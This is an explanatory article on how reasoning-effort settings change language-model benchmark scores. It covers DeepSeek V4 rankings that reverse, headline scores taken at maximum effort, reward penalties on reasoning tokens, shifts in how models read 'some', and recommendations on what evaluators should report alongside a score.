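Going from low to medium effort adds nine points and uses about 8 million more tokens, while going from medium to maximum adds five points and uses another 36 million.

Effort can matter even more in professional work. GDPval-AA v2 has judges compare two models' work on the same task and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the effort levels of Claude Opus 5 spanned 407 rating points, with about an eightfold range in tokens. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated side should then win

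$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-407/400}} \approx 91\%$$

of comparisons. Here, both sides are the same model.

### Models that change places

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion. Which of them is better at mathematics depends on the effort level.

| Benchmark | Model | No thinking | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | V4-Flash | 40.8% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| HMMT | V4-Pro | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
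| IMOAnswerBench | V4-Flash | 41.9% | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| IMOAnswerBench | V4-Pro | 35.3% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | V4-Flash | 23.1% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | V4-Pro | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |

The smaller model leads on both mathematics tests with thinking off, and the larger one leads with it on. The final gap on HMMT is small and could be due to chance. But on Apex Shortlist, another set of mathematics problems, the two models both scored about 9% without thinking, and V4-Pro was 13 points ahead at high effort.

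DeepSeek doesn't explain the reversal. If V4-Pro tends to write longer solutions, the smaller context window would have cut off more of them, but the company gives no counts to check this against.

On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests recall of facts, V4-Pro scores higher than V4-Flash at every effort level. Even V4-Flash at maximum effort scores below V4-Pro with no thinking. Writing out reasoning helped both models recall more facts, but it can't supply a fact that a model never learned.

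The ranking can also change when a tester picks different effort levels for different models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model 38 at low effort, 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at extra high and 49 at maximum. Astra scores higher than Fable 5.1 at every matching level, but Fable 5.1 at high effort beats Astra at low. Models at the same level don't necessarily write the same amount, either. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on an older version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million tokens at medium effort, slightly fewer than the 13.1 million that Fable 5.1 used at low.

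### The level behind the headline

Most headline scores come from the highest effort levels. DeepSeek's main table for V4.1-Flash compares it with its rivals at maximum effort. Its main table for V4-Pro compares that model at maximum with Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum, GPT-5.4 at extra high and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high. Artificial Analysis lists every effort level separately, but its page on Astra opens with the score at maximum, and its chart of progress over time shows only each model's highest-scoring level.

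The highest effort setting doesn't always give the highest score. Anthropic first reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that the model did best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, but corrected this to high effort two days later. Fable 5.1 scored one point lower on Artificial Analysis' index at maximum effort than at extra high. That difference may be only chance, since four of the index's nine tests are run just once per model, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

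Users often run a model at a different effort level from the one behind its headline score. Astra defaults to medium effort, as do Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Someone who never changes Astra's setting is using a model that scores 52, although the headline score is 57.

### Sums with and without paper

Many people who have learned long multiplication will get 47 × 86 wrong if they have to do it in their heads. With paper, nearly all of them will reach 4,042. Cognitive scientists describe this difference using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the knowledge a person has, and performance, what the person does with it on a particular occasion, when memory, attention and time are limited. Few English speakers can follow "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it. With time and a pencil, they can use grammar they already knew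 to work out that the dog chased the cat and the cat bit the rat.

Scores at every effort level measure performance, and a low-effort score can understate a model's competence because the model's thinking is tightly limited. But there is no agreed description of the competence behind a model's answers, so the distinction between competence and performance doesn't settle which score shows "underlying ability". One can reasonably argue for the low-effort score, the highest score a tester can obtain, or the whole curve of score against tokens.

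Low-effort scores can show differences in ability that long reasoning hides. Similarly, only some people can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, but a test that allows paper gives everyone full marks. At maximum effort, V4-Flash and V4-Pro are 0.4 points apart on HMMT, where neither has much room left to improve. Long reasoning also lets a model try several methods and check the results, so a high score may partly reflect repeated attempts and checking.

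The trouble is that a low effort level isn't a neutral view of what lies underneath. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to respond to effort values by deducting a penalty for each reasoning token, up to a maximum, from the reward for an answer. At effort $b$, the size of the penalty depends on

$$k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau},$$

where $k_0$ is its value at the lowest effort used in training, $b_{\min}$. Each rise of $\tau$ in effort cuts the penalty to about 37% of what it was. Had DeepSeek chosen a harsher penalty at the low end, the same network would probably have learned to write less there and scored lower. So the low-effort score partly measures a trade-off that the developer chose. On HMMT, a reader who trusted the scores without thinking would also conclude that V4-Flash was the better mathematician.

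The argument for using a model's highest score is that success is stronger evidence about ability than failure. A model that reliably solves new problems at some effort setting can evidently solve them, but if it fails at low effort, the only problem may have been too few reasoning tokens.

The highest score, however, depends on how much work the tester put into getting it. At maximum effort, V4.1-Flash solved 65.5% of the software tasks in DeepSWE when it worked through a program called OpenCode, and 74.2% through another called mini-SWE. These programs pass the model's commands to a computer and return the results. Switching from OpenCode to mini-SWE raised the score about as much as increasing the effort from 25 to 100 with mini-SWE, which raised it from 66.0% to 74.2%. Taking the best of several results also slightly overstates performance. If five settings are equally good and each measured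 score has a standard error of one point, the best of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

One argument for reporting the whole curve is that two models can reach the same score with very different token use. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), both models scored 53 at maximum effort on the version of the index then in use, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. Kaiser and colleagues also found a difference in token efficiency on their state-tracking benchmark, where GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, at 92% against 89%, but o3 gave more correct answers per token.

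*FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) plotted accuracy against tokens, with each effort level as a separate point. The team used tokens instead of prices because prices change.

A curve takes several times as much testing as a single score, and when two models' curves cross, they don't show which model is better overall. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model, so equal token counts don't mean equal computation. Even so, a curve loses the least information, because readers can get both the low-effort score and the highest score from it, but can't work out the curve from either score. For V4-Flash and V4-Pro, reporting only one of those scores would be misleading.

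### Matching the score to the purpose

The direct score is often the right one for comparing architectures. A researcher who wants to know what a network can compute in one pass has to stop it from writing out steps, because those steps can make up for a missing mechanism. Ye and colleagues needed direct answers to show what recurrence added to Qwen3.5-4B, and they trained both versions on the same games. Low-effort scores of commercial models are a poor substitute because those models differ in training data as well as architecture, and many still write some reasoning at low effort.

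Predicting performance under a time limit requires scores from effort levels that fit the limit. An assistant that has to start answering within ten seconds can run Astra at medium effort, so the relevant score is 52. Token counts alone aren't enough for this prediction, because time also depends on how fast a model writes and how many steps it takes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports both score and time for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. In a simulation of response times, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. For a hard deadline, the number of tasks finished in time also matters, because the average doesn't show whether a few tasks ran very long.

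Safety decisions should rely on the highest score a model can achieve. If a developer is testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a low score at low effort is weak evidence that it couldn't, since an attacker can raise the effort. The developer should test several ways of connecting the model to tools and several effort levels, because the highest level may not be the most effective.

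Even then, the best score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better prompt. An upper bound needs a margin above that score, and the effort curve can help set it. The margin should be larger if the score is still rising steeply at the highest effort tested than if it has levelled off.

### When *some* may mean *all*

More effort sometimes changes how a model understands the question. None of the three positions allows for this, because all are based on the assumption that more effort makes a model better or worse at the same task.

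If a speaker says "some students passed", listeners usually conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. Linguists call this inference an implicature. Similarly, "tea or coffee" usually suggests one or the other, while in logic "or" allows both. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested whether thinking changes how models read these words. In one item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say whether the speaker thinks at least one boy doesn't. A model that answers "yes" has chosen the everyday reading over the literal one.

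Of 40 open models, 30 read "some", "or", or both more literally when they thought at full length. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading 28 percentage points less often for "some" and 36 points less often for "or" than it did with thinking off. GPT-5 chose it about 20 points less often for each word at high effort than at minimal effort. But thinking made Qwen3-8B more accurate on figurative language, where the meaning depends on context, so it didn't simply become worse at understanding speakers.

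Both readings of "some" are legitimate. The same replies would show a loss from thinking if the benchmark's answer key used the everyday reading, and a gain if it used the literal one.

The change also reverses direction as the thinking budget grows. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 128 tokens, it chose the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often than with thinking off. Its preference for that reading fell below the thinking-off level only at budgets above 512 tokens. Answers forced at successive points in the reasoning showed the same pattern, with the everyday reading early on and the literal one by the end. Testing only the lowest and highest settings would miss the rise in between.

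The effect varies by model and question format. Thinking made both DeepSeek-V4 models read "some" less literally, by 9 points for V4-Pro and 17 for V4-Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less literal in the yes-or-no version, but it became more literal when it had three options. The distinction between competence and performance doesn't fit this case well, because "some" has no single correct reading that extra tokens could help a model reach, whereas a person multiplying on paper is already trying to find a particular product.

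### What to state beside a score

A published score needs more beside it than the correctness, token counts and truncation that Kaiser and colleagues record.

A published score should be accompanied by the effort level, whatever defines that level (such as the numerical value behind DeepSeek's "low"), and whether it is the default. The prompt, tools and sampling settings should also be reported. Artificial Analysis normally runs non-reasoning models at temperature 0, which means the model always picks its most probable token, with at most 16,384 output tokens. For reasoning models, it uses a temperature of 0.6, unless the developer recommends another, and the longest output the developer allows. The two groups therefore differ in randomness and output limit as well as in reasoning.

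A model's score can depend more on the benchmark version than on the effort level. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort has scored 66, 53 and 49 on different versions of the Intelligence Index. This 17-point spread is larger than the gap between its best and worst effort levels on either version for which Artificial Analysis published the full range of effort levels.

A reader also needs to know which model answered. Anthropic can pass requests that its safety filters flag to an older Claude model, and these replies made up about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on the index. For the earlier Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators disagreed about whether to include such replies. Some wanted to measure the model alone, and others wanted the results a customer would get. Both choices are sensible if the report states which one the evaluator made.

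When a model grades the answers, the grader's effort level is part of how the score is measured. Artificial Analysis publishes its graders' effort levels. For one of its tests of office work, it checks the results with Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort.

A developer that reports only the best of several effort levels should list the others and say how often it repeated each run. Averages over different kinds of question should also be broken down. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. Thinking raised the model's score on questions about the rules by 6.5 points and lowered its score on applying them to cases by 7.6, so its total score changed by only 0.6. Where more than one answer is defensible, as with "some", the report should give the share of each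 answer at each level.

Testers could report much of this without extra work because they already have the data. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has reported cost, time and tokens per task for every model. Astra's default result could be reported as "Intelligence Index version 5, medium effort, score 52, 18.2 million output tokens, 6.6 minutes per task". To tell whether Astra lost points through wrong answers or unfinished ones, readers would still need to know what share of its replies hit the output limit.
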